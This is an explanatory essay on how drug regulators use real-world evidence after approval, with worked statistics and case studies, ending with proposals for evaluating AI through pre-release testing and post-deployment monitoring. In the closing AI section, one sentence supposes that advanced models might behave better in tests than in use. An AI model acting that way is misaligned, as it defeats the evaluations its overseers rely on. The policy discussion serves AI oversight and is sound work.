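# Real-world evidence in drug regulation as a model for evaluating AI after release

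## Why drug regulators use evidence from ordinary care

A drug regulator is a public body that decides which medicines companies may sell, and for which uses. Two of the largest are the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union. Both base their decisions mainly on clinical trials, experiments in which researchers give a drug to volunteers under controlled conditions. Once doctors prescribe the drug, both keep gathering evidence from health records, insurance claims, disease registries and reports of harm, and they change the drug's official instructions when that evidence warrants it. Much of this later evidence is called real-world evidence. Several researchers and institutes have proposed evaluating AI systems in the same way, with tests before release and organised evidence from use afterwards. Whether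 this approach suits AI depends partly on why drug regulators needed evidence from use, and on how much they rely on it.

### From trial to label

The *New drugs* section of the U.S. Code bars anyone from putting a new drug on the interstate market without an approved application. A company supports its application with three phases of trials. In phase 1, about 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose and see how the body handles it. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients with the disease take it, and researchers look for early signs of benefit and common side effects. Phase 3 usually enrols between a few hundred and about 3,000 patients and is normally a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug and who gets a placebo or an older treatment. The groups then differ systematically only in their treatment, so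 if one group does better, the drug is the likely reason.

Regulators approve a drug for an indication, meaning a specific medical use, such as treating one type of leukaemia in adults. Doctors in the United States may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company may not promote it for those uses until the regulator approves them too. The approved uses are listed in the label, a document that also states the doses, risks and warnings, and whose wording the regulator must approve. When regulators learn something new about a drug already on sale, the information usually ends up in the label.

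### What 3,000 patients cannot show

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a fraction p of the people who take it, and n people take it in a trial. The chance that the trial produces no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with zero cases is the p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a trial of 3,000 patients produces no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, about 2,000 cases would occur if two million people went on to take the drug.

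The figure of 3,000 is also generous. If half the participants get a placebo, only 1,500 take the drug, and the trial can rule out only harms that affect more than 1 patient in 500. If only 300 of those 1,500 stay on the drug for a year, the trial cannot rule out a harm that takes a year to appear and affects 1 patient in 100.

The rule also assumes a harm so distinctive that a single case would reveal it. Heart attacks, however, happen without any drug. Suppose 1% of patients would have one during the trial anyway and the drug raises this to 1.1%, the same extra 1 in 1,000. With 1,500 patients in each group, researchers should expect 15 heart attacks among those not taking the drug and 16 or 17 among those taking it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increased risk at the usual 5% significance level, they would need roughly 160,000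 patients in each group.

Trials before approval also often leave out the kinds of patients and settings that doctors meet in practice, as Gavin, Sundermann and Wieland point out in *Leveraging real-world data for safety signal detection and risk management* (2025). All three work for companies in the health-data and trials business, but the point is not in dispute. The FDA explains in its *Framework for FDA's Real-World Evidence Program* (2018) that trial designers restrict eligibility partly because a drug's effect is easier to detect in a narrowly defined group. But that restriction makes it harder to tell which patients the drug works for.

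The studies that the FDA requires companies to do after approval illustrate the questions that trials leave open. *CDER Postmarketing Studies that Used Real-World Evidence*, a list from the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER), includes several examples. The maker of Elelyso, which treats a rare inherited disorder called Gaucher disease, had to study the drug's effects on pregnancy and newborns. The maker of Vimizim, for another rare inherited disorder, had to follow patients for ten years. Opioid manufacturers had to measure how often long-term use for chronic pain leads to misuse, addiction, overdose or death. Their findings led to changes in opioid labels in December 2025, almost thirty years after OxyContin, one of the drugs studied, entered the US market.

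### Real-world data and real-world evidence

Real-world data are health data that hospitals, insurers, registries and others collect routinely, outside traditional clinical trials. Real-world evidence is what analysts conclude from such data about a product's use, benefits or risks. The FDA distinguishes the two because careful analysis cannot make up for records that lack the relevant outcome, and a careless comparison can give wrong conclusions even when the records are excellent.

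Real-world evidence can come from randomized trials as well as from observational studies, which compare people who received different treatments in ordinary life, without researchers assigning the treatments. Many people think the term covers only observational studies, and Congress's first definition, in 2016, excluded evidence from "randomized" clinical trials. In 2017 Congress replaced that word with "traditional", according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Utilizing real world evidence*. In the FDA's usage, a traditional trial runs on a research apparatus largely separate from ordinary care, with its own staff, visit schedule and forms. A trial can assign treatment by chance without most of that apparatus.

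ADAPTABLE, an example trial in the FDA's framework, was designed to randomise 20,000 heart patients to one of two common aspirin doses. The researchers found candidates through computer searches of health records and set no treatment protocol beyond the dose. They planned to identify deaths, heart attacks and strokes from health records and insurance claims. In Sweden, the VALIDATE-SWEDEHEART trial used a national heart registry to enrol patients, randomise them between two anticoagulants and follow them up. In December 2022, the FDA approved a new use of Actemra (tocilizumab) based partly on a randomised trial that took its main outcome, death within 28 days, from national death records.

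How patients came to receive one treatment rather than another matters more to how far a result can be trusted than whether it is called real-world evidence. Random assignment makes the comparison fair even when the data come from billing systems. When doctors choose the treatment, there may be confounding, the distortion that arises when something influences both who gets a treatment and the outcome. For instance, sicker patients may get the newer drug and then die more often for reasons unrelated to it.

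### What Congress asked for, and the FDA's three questions

The push to use such evidence more widely came from section 3022 of the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016. It required the FDA to set up a programme to evaluate the use of real-world evidence to help support new indications for approved drugs and to help support or satisfy requirements for studies after approval. The FDA had two years to draft a framework and five to draft guidance for companies. The guidance that followed included a final text on registries, which the FDA (2023) issued that December.

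Both purposes concern drugs already on the market, which regulators know a good deal about before they receive the new evidence. Congress did not forbid other uses, but it wrote into the U.S. Code that nothing in the section alters the standards of evidence for approval, including the requirement of "substantial evidence" that a drug works. A company that submits a different kind of evidence must still meet the same standards.

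The FDA met its deadline with the 2018 framework, which comes down to three questions about any study a company submits.

1. Are the data fit for use? They have to be reliable, and they have to contain the treatment, the outcome and the patient characteristics that matter. Insurance claims generally capture a stay in hospital. They are poor at showing that a depression got worse or a joint hurt more, and neither claims nor health records consistently note smoking or obesity.
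2. Can the design of the trial or study provide adequate scientific evidence to answer the regulatory question, or help to answer it? Here the FDA holds that randomised trials have the stronger scientific justification, while allowing that observational studies may be credible.
3. Does the conduct of the study meet FDA requirements, for example on monitoring and data collection?

In the framework, the FDA also raises a concern specific to existing data. Anyone with a database can cheaply run an analysis many times, changing the design a little each time, and then submit a favourable result as though it were the only one. Many clinical trials must be listed in a public register, which makes this harder to hide, but observational studies had no such requirement when the FDA wrote the framework.

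### Common for safety, rare for effectiveness

The FDA had long used routine data to monitor the safety of drugs after approval, chiefly through Sentinel, its network for querying insurance and pharmacy records. It said its use of such data to assess effectiveness was "much more limited" and mainly in cancer and rare diseases.

There are two good reasons for the imbalance. Doctors prescribe a drug because they expect it to benefit the patient, so their reasons for prescribing are related to the outcome that a study of effectiveness measures. This is less of a problem when studying an unsuspected side effect, since nobody chose the drug with it in mind. Also, a company can usually run another trial to test whether its drug works, but nobody will run one with 160,000 patients per group to look for a slight rise in heart attacks.

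Where the FDA has accepted real-world evidence of benefit, a randomised trial was often impractical or unethical. For example, the agency first approved Blincyto (blinatumomab), for an acute leukaemia that had returned or resisted treatment, based on a trial in which every patient received the drug. The comparison group was 694 similar patients, selected from more than 2,000 past records in Europe and the United States. The FDA still required a randomised trial afterwards to verify the benefit.

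Later cases appear in the FDA's *CDER Drug Approvals that Used Real-World Evidence*, which describes thirteen examples. In 2021 the FDA approved Prograf (tacrolimus), a drug against organ rejection, for lung transplants, based partly on a study of a US transplant registry. The study counted graft failures and deaths in the first year, which a registry is unlikely to miss. The evidence for Gamifant (emapalumab) was less clear. Two trials tested it in patients with a dangerous immune overreaction, without a control group, and the result was borderline (p = 0.056 against a preset target of 40% complete responses). The FDA recommended that the company find a comparison group, and the company assembled one from patient charts at nine centres. The agency approved the new use in June 2025, judging the two populations comparable enough despite some limitations.

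The real-world data mattered much less in other entries on the same list. For Vimpat (lacosamide), an epilepsy drug, the data only added safety information on a new starting dose for children. For Onapgo (apomorphine), a Parkinson's treatment, the company pooled 63 patients from European medical records with 11 from trials and found no documented serious adverse events. By the rule of three, with zero events in 74 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. The FDA counted the data towards approval but found the adverse event records too weak to put in the label.

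In a December 2025 news release, the FDA counted 35 drugs, biologics (medicines made from living organisms or cells) or vaccines whose applications had included real-world evidence since 2016. That is about four a year, and the figure covers everything from Prograf's registry study to supplementary safety data. The count for medical devices was higher, at over 250 authorisations, though the rate had levelled off. In the same release, the FDA dropped its requirement that companies always provide identifiable data on individual patients for certain device submissions, a requirement it blamed for much of the low use of real-world evidence.

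IQVIA (2026), which sells health data and research services, cites a 2026 FDA report with 73 device examples from 2020 to 2025. These are illustrations, so they do not update the earlier total of 250. The FDA also treats its published lists as examples from 2011 onward, and they include reviews that led to no action.

### Europe's network

Much American real-world evidence on effectiveness comes from companies making a case for their own product. In Europe, the EMA has had a service since 2022, called DARWIN EU, that carries out studies at the regulator's request. According to the EMA's *Data Analysis and Real World Interrogation Network (DARWIN EU)* page, as of 2026 the network had delivered about 110 studies and drew on about 40 data partners, including hospitals and registries, with records on some 250 million patients. Each partner converts its records to a common format. A coordination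 centre at the Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam conducts the studies with the partners, who send it their results.

Records in a common format can still differ in quality. The EMA's *Data Quality Framework for EU medicines regulation*, which its human medicines committee adopted in March 2026, addresses the FDA's first question in more detail. It sets out five dimensions of quality: reliability (whether the data are correct), extensiveness (whether there are enough), coherence (whether they are uniform), timeliness, and relevance (whether they are the right type). The EMA declined to set pass marks. Instead, an assessor has to judge a dataset against the research question, so the same hospital records may be good enough for counting prescriptions but not for comparing survival.

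Most of the network's studies address more modest questions than whether a drug works. The EMA's fourth annual report on its *Real-world evidence framework to support EU regulatory decision-making* lists 88 studies completed or under way between February 2025 and February 2026, 73 of them through DARWIN EU. The largest group, about a third, looked at how doctors use medicines. Others measured how common a disease is or checked whether a planned study was feasible, and about one in six concerned safety. The period also included the first DARWIN EU study to compare the effectiveness of cancer treatments, which matched lung cancer patients on immunotherapy with similar patients on chemotherapy. For pembrolizumab, the most used of the immunotherapies, it found a survival benefit in line with the earlier trials.

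A DARWIN EU study takes a median of 4.8 months from approved protocol to results, which is quick for research but too slow for regulators who want an answer in weeks. The EMA also asked the people who had requested completed studies how the results had been used, but only 27 of 40 replied. About 30% of those who replied, representing around eight studies, said that the results had supported a formal regulatory decision, and 44% said that the work had improved clinical or methodological knowledge.

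A study of clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that has not responded to other treatment, did contribute to a decision. Clozapine can cause agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells, so patients have needed years of blood tests, which is thought to be one reason doctors underuse it. The study followed more than 40,000 new users in five European databases. Agranulocytosis was very rare, and most cases occurred in the first two months. The EMA's safety committee weighed this with other evidence and recommended less frequent testing.

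## How patient data lead to a label change, and how far to trust them

The clozapine study helped relax a precaution, but evidence gathered after approval more often leads to a new warning. Of 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 32% later had a safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a safety notice or a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label. Landes and Auker-Howlett (2024), in *Current philosophical perspectives on drug approval in the real world*, cite these figures as evidence that regulators approve too many unsafe drugs. Only three of the drugs were withdrawn, while 43 gained boxed warnings.

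### Adverse event reports

The evidence for a warning often starts with adverse event reports. In the United States, doctors and patients can tell the FDA about any harm that followed the use of a drug, and manufacturers must forward the reports they receive. Since March 2026 the reports have gone into the FDA's Adverse Event Monitoring System, which replaced a drug database called FAERS.

The database does not show how many people took each drug, so analysts compare reports with other reports. Here is an invented example.

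| | Reports of the event | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 40 | b = 960 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,000 | d = 197,000 |

The reporting odds ratio is (a/b) ÷ (c/d), or ad/bc. Here it is (40 × 197,000) / (960 × 2,000), about 4.1, so the odds that a report mentions the event are about four times as high for this drug as for the others. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), about 0.16, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.0 to 5.6. Analysts commonly treat a ratio as a signal (a reason to investigate) if the whole interval lies above 1 and there are at least a few reports.

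The ratio compares numbers of reports, so it can't show how often the drug harms patients. The 40 reports are 4% of the reports about the drug, but the percentage of patients affected depends on how many people took it. Forty cases would be 1 in 250 if 10,000 people took the drug and 1 in 250,000 if ten million did, and the ratio would be 4.1 either way. Many cases also go unreported, and the share that people report can change. Suppose half of the 960 other reports concern nausea, and doctors stop reporting it. Then b falls to 480 and the ratio doubles to 8.2, although no more patients have been harmed. A news story about the event can also raise the ratio by prompting more reports of it, which increases a.

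Raw percentages are just as easy to misread. *Mining the FAERS database reveals new safety signals for 120 mg denosumab* (2026) covers 10,963 reports about the high dose of a bone drug, and 12% of them record a death. Doctors give that dose to people with cancer, many of whom would have died even if they had not taken the drug.

Reports are still useful because they cover every drug on the market and can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for. The FDA screens them regularly and publishes a quarterly list of potential signals. A listing means that the agency is looking into the matter, not that it has found the drug responsible.

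### Sentinel and the 2007 powers

To estimate how often a drug harms people, the FDA needs to know how many people took it and how many of them were harmed. It can get both numbers from Sentinel, which works much like DARWIN EU. The FDA specifies a question, and the partners, mostly insurers and health systems, run the same program on their own records and return summary results. The agency can then compare how often people went to hospital with the suspected harm after starting the drug and after starting a different drug for the same condition.

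In the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, Congress ordered the FDA to build such a system and gave it the power to require new warnings on drug labels. Until then, the agency had to negotiate warnings with companies. The FDA and the manufacturer of the painkiller Vioxx agreed on new label wording more than a year after the agency's advisers had discussed the drug's heart risk.

The 2007 Act lets the FDA order a company to study a serious risk after approval. The agency must first find that adverse event reports and Sentinel are not enough to assess the risk, and it can require a clinical trial only if an observational study would not be sufficient. The Act also lets the FDA order changes to a label. Once the agency notifies a company of new safety information, the company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why none is needed. If the agency and the company disagree,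 they normally have another 30 days to discuss it, and the FDA then has 15 days to issue an order. Withdrawing approval is a separate and usually slower procedure, which the FDA completed in 2023 for Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth.

### Denosumab in dialysis patients

Denosumab, sold as Prolia, is an injection that slows the loss of bone. The FDA approved it in 2010 for women with osteoporosis after menopause, based on a three-year trial of 7,868 women. Hardly any of them had severe kidney disease, and none was on dialysis. But people with chronic kidney disease have several times the usual risk of fractures, and kidney specialists became interested in denosumab because it is potent and the body clears it without the kidneys (Lloret, Jørgensen and Evenepoel, 2024, *Denosumab-induced hypocalcemia in patients treated with dialysis*).

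The drug also reduces the flow of calcium from bone into the blood. If blood calcium falls too low, it can cause seizures and dangerous heart rhythms. *Severe hypocalcemia following a single injection of denosumab* (Talreja, 2012) described severely low calcium in one patient with impaired kidneys. Australia's regulator issued notices about the risk in 2013, but doctors at one Adelaide hospital went on to see eight more cases by early 2017. *Denosumab-Induced Severe Hypocalcaemia in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Jalleh, Basu and colleagues, 2018) reported that seven of those patients needed inpatient care.

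Nobody could tell from these cases how common the problem was. Bird and colleagues (2024), an FDA-led team, measured this in *Severe Hypocalcemia With Denosumab Among Older Female Dialysis-Dependent Patients*. They used records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, rather than Sentinel. Among women on dialysis aged 65 or over, they compared 1,523 who started denosumab between 2013 and 2020 with 1,281 who started bisphosphonates, older osteoporosis drugs taken as tablets. They weighted the patients so that the two groups had similar recorded characteristics, and counted both blood tests showing severely low calcium and emergency treatment for it. Within 12 weeks, 41.1% of the denosumab group had severely low calcium, against 2.0% of the bisphosphonate group. *Beyond Bone Remodeling* reports low calcium of any severity in 0.05% to 1.7% of ordinary osteoporosis patients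 on denosumab.

The FDA warned doctors about the risk in November 2022, when it had early results. In January 2024 it added a boxed warning for patients with advanced kidney disease, more than 13 years after approval and nearly 12 after Talreja's report.

### How confounding creates a false harm

A comparison like Bird's could mislead if the women who got denosumab were already more likely to develop low calcium. Suppose that patients with severe disease have a 20% risk of some harm and patients with mild disease have a 5% risk, whatever they take. If doctors give a new drug to a group in which 80% have severe disease, 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17% of the group will suffer the harm. If they give an older drug to a group in which 20% have severe disease, the share will be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%, so the new drug will appear to roughly double the risk.

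The difference disappears when analysts compare severe cases with severe cases and mild cases with mild cases. When dozens of characteristics matter, they often estimate each patient's probability of receiving the drug, called a propensity score, and compare patients with similar scores.

Analysts can adjust only for what the records contain. Suppose the records list only half of the severe patients as severe and the rest as mild. Among patients listed as mild, two-thirds of those on the new drug are actually severe, and 15% come to harm. Only one in nine of those on the older drug is actually severe, and 6.7% come to harm. Even after the analyst adjusts for recorded severity, the new drug looks more than twice as dangerous among patients listed as mild, although it is harmless.

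Confounding is a much less plausible explanation for the denosumab result, because the risk of severely low calcium differed about twentyfold. To produce that difference by itself, a hidden factor would have to be at least 20 times as common in the denosumab group and also raise that risk at least twentyfold. Many of the effects that regulators study are a doubling or less, which an ordinary difference between patients can produce.

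### Designing the study as a trial

Some errors come from a study's design, and adjusting for patients' characteristics does not remove them. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients leaving hospital, 10% of those still alive die in each half-year. After six months, half of the survivors start a drug that does nothing. An analyst sorts everyone by whether they ever took the drug and counts deaths over the year. Of the 450 who took it, 45 (10%) die. Of the 550 who did not, 145 (26%) die, because that group includes all 100 who died before they could have started. The drug therefore appears to cut the death rate by more than half. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because patients had to survive the first six months to count as users.

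A randomised trial avoids this mistake by starting follow-up for both groups when it assigns the treatment. In target trial emulation, researchers write down the trial they would have run and follow that plan as closely as the records allow. They specify who is eligible, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts and ends, which outcome to count and how to analyse it. They adjust for recorded differences between the groups instead of randomising. In the example, they would start follow-up at six months for everyone and find 10% mortality in both groups.

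Such studies also normally include only people starting a drug. Patients who react badly tend to stop early or die, so studying long-term users makes the drug look safer than it is. A study of long-term clozapine users, for instance, would miss most cases of agranulocytosis, because they occur in the first two months.

These mistakes are common. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found immortal time bias in 57% of observational studies and the loss of susceptible patients in 44%. The paper also describes a Swedish registry study that emulated a trial of when to start dialysis. Both the emulation and the trial found that timing made little difference to deaths, while conventional analyses with time-related biases suggested that it mattered.

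Emulation cannot correct for a cause that nobody recorded, such as a patient's income in an insurance database. It also cannot supply a missing diagnosis or make patients take their tablets as consistently as they would in a trial. Researchers can calculate how large such an error would have to be to overturn their result, as in the denosumab example. The international guidance on drug safety studies that the FDA issued in March 2026 discusses this kind of calculation, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Releases New Guidance on Real-World Drug Safety Studies*.

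### RCT-DUPLICATE: 32 trials compared with insurance claims

Researchers can see how much error remains by emulating real trials and comparing the results. The largest planned attempt is RCT-DUPLICATE, run from Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard Medical School with US government funding, including from the FDA. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) covers 30 completed trials and two that were still running when the team emulated them.

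The team chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and main patient characteristics could be identified in insurance claims. For each trial, they selected people in three US claims databases who were starting the relevant drugs and met the trial's entry criteria. They then used propensity scores to balance the groups on more than 100 characteristics. Doctors do not prescribe placebos, so for placebo-controlled trials the team used a comparison group of people starting another drug that they expected not to affect the outcome. They registered every protocol before comparing outcomes between treatments.

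The comparison between claims data and LEADER, a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide, shows how much adjustment can matter. In the trial, patients on liraglutide had heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths at 0.87 times the rate of patients on placebo (the hazard ratio). In the claims data, the ratio was 0.57 before adjustment and 0.82 after.

The table shows three measures of agreement. The first is the correlation between the effects found in the trials and in the databases. The second is the share of database estimates that fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. The third is the share of pairs whose difference was less than 1.96 times its standard error, small enough to be chance. The final two rows come from the review by Wang and colleagues, a separate team in London and Vancouver, who collected 106 pairs from 49 publications, including 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE.

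| | Pairs | Correlation | Inside trial's interval | Difference compatible with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 66% | 75% |
| Closely emulated | 16 | 0.93 | 88% | 88% |
| Not closely emulated | 16 | 0.53 | 50% | 69% |
| London and Vancouver review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 69% | 79% |
| Closely emulated | 62 | 0.83 | 79% | 87% |

Optimists conclude that database studies are usually right when they address the same question as the trial. The IMPACT trial of a three-drug inhaler for chronic lung disease and the claims study paired with it addressed different questions. The inhaler reduced flare-ups in the trial (hazard ratio 0.85), but the claims study found more of them (1.13). Many of the trial's participants had already been taking three drugs, and those assigned to a two-drug inhaler had to give one up, so the trial partly measured the effect of taking away a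 treatment, which the claims study did not. In *Design differences explain variation in results*, Heyard and colleagues reanalysed 29 of the pairs and traced much of the disagreement to three features of the trials: making patients stop an existing treatment, starting treatment in hospital (where claims do not record drugs), and effects that took a long time to appear.

The team has also used database studies to predict the results of seven trials that were still under way, as Wang and Schneeweiss (2026) described in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative*. Six have reported, and in four the difference between the prediction and the trial result was compatible with chance. For SOUL, a trial of semaglutide tablets, the claims data gave 0.54 before adjustment and 0.85 after it, and the trial result was 0.86. One of the four, PRONOUNCE, stopped early, and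 its interval was so wide (0.59 to 2.79) that almost any prediction would have passed.

Sceptics can object that the team picked trials that claims data seemed able to reproduce, and defined "closely emulated" only after doing the studies. The overall correlation ranges from 0.44 to 0.86 depending on which one or two outlying pairs are removed. In the London and Vancouver review, only 35% of the publications had a publicly registered protocol, and the researchers emulating a trial generally knew its result before they began.

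Even close emulation did not always reproduce a trial's result. ONTARGET, a trial of two blood pressure drugs, found no difference between them (a ratio of 1.01), but a claims study that met the criteria for close emulation found a 17% lower rate of cardiovascular events with one of them (confidence interval 10% to 23%). SAVOR-TIMI found that a diabetes drug had no cardiovascular benefit (1.00), while the claims study found a 19% benefit. The team had expected problems with that comparison, because the drug standing in for placebo was much cheaper and claims data contain little information about patients' wealth. An older analysis of 29 reviews, *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* (2021), found that observational results differed little from trial results on average, but that the differences were extreme in 43% of comparisons.

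I think the sceptics' point about individual studies is the more important one for regulators, because they decide on one drug at a time and cannot rely on errors averaging out.

The evidence supports trusting a database study most when the effect is large, the study compares two active drugs, and the records capture the outcome well. There is much less reason to trust a study that claims a benefit of 10% or 20% over a stand-in for placebo.

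Wang and Schneeweiss propose testing the method on each drug before relying on it. Researchers would first emulate a completed trial of the drug. If the results agreed well enough, they would use the same data and design to study a new use, and check whether the conclusion would still hold with an error as large as in the first comparison. For example, they could compare a study of a blood thinner after hip replacement with a completed trial, then extend the study to knee replacement. The approach assumes that the error is about the same size for both uses, which nobody can verify without running a trial of the new use.

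### The dispute over patient-level data

All these checks require access to patient-level data, which list each person's diagnoses, prescriptions and outcomes rather than only totals. With these data, a reviewer can rerun an analysis using a different definition of the outcome, look for duplicate patients and trace an entry back to a hospital.

Two papers from May 2020 show what can happen when nobody can do this. Both relied on a database from Surgisphere, a small US company. One, in *The Lancet*, described 96,032 Covid-19 patients in 671 hospitals and linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths. Within days, the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its own randomised trial. Outside researchers then noticed implausible figures, including more deaths in Australia than the country had recorded by that date. Surgisphere refused to give independent auditors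 the full data, and on 4 June *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the papers. No statistical adjustment could have helped, because the doubt was about whether the records were genuine.

*Real-World Data* (Sutter, 2022) reported that FDA inspectors also want access to individual records to make sure that companies are not selecting only favourable data. But many registries and data networks release only totals, or do not allow companies to pass on individual records.

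In December 2025 the FDA relaxed its demand for patient-level data in device submissions, but by less than its announcement suggested. *FDA loosens restrictions on using patient-level RWD in medical device submissions* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that, under the final guidance, companies should still try to obtain these data where they are accessible. If a company cannot, the FDA will still evaluate the study, and the company should explain how the lack of individual data affects the evidence. The 2023 draft had already recognised that companies could not always get the data. The law firm Morgan Lewis doubts that the change will make much difference, because companies must still document in detail that their data are fit for use (*Awash in Data, FDA Removes a Barrier in Real-World Evidence Generation*, 2026).

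A registry that cannot release its records could still run a regulator's program on them, which would make the results easier to trust than a table of totals alone. In Sentinel, the FDA normally sees only summary results, but it knows who holds the records and specifies the analysis they run. Surgisphere's readers had neither safeguard. Even with this arrangement, an inspector could not compare an entry with the patient's chart.

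In December 2025, the FDA said only that it would consider a similar change for drugs. In late 2026, it asked for ideas on how companies could submit patient-level data more effectively in drug applications, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on addressing patient-level data challenges for RWD/RWE*. That wording suggests the agency still wants individual records for drugs and is looking for easier ways to get them.

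## Proposals to balance AI testing before release with monitoring afterwards

When a drug company gives the FDA individual patient records, it usually does so because it wants permission to sell a drug for a new use. In most countries, AI developers don't need permission to release a model. Anyone who wants to evaluate AI the way regulators evaluate drugs therefore has to decide how to divide effort between testing before release and monitoring afterwards, and what would make companies do either.

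### Does heavy testing weaken monitoring?

In December 2024, Microsoft began asking outside experts how eight fields test risky products: civil aviation, cybersecurity, banking, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. According to Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025), the drug experts pointed to a potential trade-off, in which emphasizing testing before approval weakens monitoring afterwards. Amanda Craig Deckard, who works on public policy at Microsoft, explained why in the last episode of the company's podcast about the study, *AI Testing and Evaluation*. Drug companies have a strong reason to finish the tests that decide whether they can sell a drug but a weaker reason to finish those required after approval, and regulators with limited resources do not always make them do so. In cybersecurity, which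 has put less emphasis on testing before release, companies came to rely on outside researchers who find flaws in products already on sale and report them, sometimes for a reward.

Drug companies leave many post-approval studies unfinished, though a few experts' impressions cannot establish that one kind of testing crowds out the other. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had committed to 85 studies after approval, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

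Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who was one of Microsoft's drug experts, puts more weight on the approval decision. In an earlier episode of Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, he called the FDA a "veto player" and argued that companies would run fewer randomised trials without it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) also describes control over market entry as potentially a regulator's strongest power, because that is when companies most want to comply. It finds that both the FDA's powers and its record are weaker after approval. If this is right, a regulator that relaxed its demands before release would not automatically get better monitoring in exchange, and might get less evidence overall.

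The history of Makena, an injection for preventing premature birth, supports this second view. The FDA approved it in February 2011 through an accelerated procedure, which lets a company sell a drug on early or indirect evidence if it agrees to confirm the benefit later. The main evidence was a trial of 463 women who had already had a premature baby. About 36% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. Results from the follow-up trial of about 1,700 women came only in 2019, partly because few American women would risk getting a placebo once doctors could prescribe the drug. The trial found no benefit, with 11.0% of the women on Makena giving birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, but the manufacturer contested this, and the drug remained approved until April 2023.

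The FDA accepted less evidence than usual before approving this drug and then waited eight years for the rest, so heavy testing before approval did not displace monitoring in this case. The company had to run the second trial as a condition of approval, but it could keep selling the drug for four years after that trial failed. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA power to require that a follow-up trial be under way before it grants this kind of approval.

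Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies try to stay on good terms with the FDA because their profits depend on future approvals. An AI regulator with control over releases could use the same leverage more often, because leading AI developers release new models every few months. It could hold back a company's next model until the company had reported properly on the last one.

### Who would collect the evidence, and who would act on it

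The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) offers the fullest design, modelled on the FDA's regulation of high-risk medical devices. It covers foundation models, which are general-purpose systems such as GPT-4 that other companies build products on. Developers would test and document a model, outside auditors would check it, and a regulator would decide whether it could go on sale. Sector regulators would then approve high-risk uses. After release, developers and the companies building on their models would disclose incidents and near misses, and an ombudsman would take complaints. If serious harm or misuse came to light, developers, deployers and hosting sites would have to restrict, suspend or retire the model. The institute acknowledges that compliance costs could favour large companies, and that the FDA's methods suit products with narrow uses.

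Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a regulator could run such a system yet. What they call approval regulation requires a company to test a product before releasing it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow the release. This suits drugs because a molecule stays the same, so researchers can pool the experience of thousands of patients. But a customer can train an AI model further or connect it to new tools, and the regulator then has to decide whether the model is still the product it approved.

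Drug reviewers also know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and how to estimate their probability, whereas AI testers tend to test for dangers they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in US house prices. Training might also lead advanced models to behave better in tests than in use. A failed drug usually does no harm in storage, but a thief could steal and use an AI model that its developer never released, so a check before release may come too late.

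Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval before AI models are released. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers over medicines already on sale. Review before sale came in 1938, after an untested medicine killed more than 100 people, and a requirement to prove effectiveness followed in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could similarly learn what to test AI for under lighter rules that require developers to register models and report test results and incidents to the government. The risk of learning this way is that the first severe AI accident might be much harder to recover from than a bad batch of medicine.

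*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with incident reports. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures, while users and others could report lesser harms voluntarily. A central office would pass each report to the agency with expertise in the field, such as the FDA for a medical product or the road safety regulator for a car. Those agencies would act under their existing powers, including recalls, and outside researchers would get anonymised data. Companies may not want to report incidents that could expose them to lawsuits, so the proposal would shield those that report promptly and honestly, much as US aviation rules protect pilots who report their own mistakes.

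Like adverse event reports for drugs, these reports would not show how common a problem is. Gailmard and colleagues say that regulators would also need data on how much people use each system.

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) want governments to request data on how AI is used and the harm it causes, or compel companies to supply them, and then link them. Companies that host a model can see how much each sector or region uses it, and companies that build applications know what people use them for, such as therapy or screening job applications. Evidence of harm mostly comes from incident reports, surveys and public sources. If complaints about discrimination in hiring rose, for example, officials could use the linked data to check whether complaints had risen faster than use, and whether many employers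 relied on the same model. They could then seek new safeguards or changes to how companies deploy the model.

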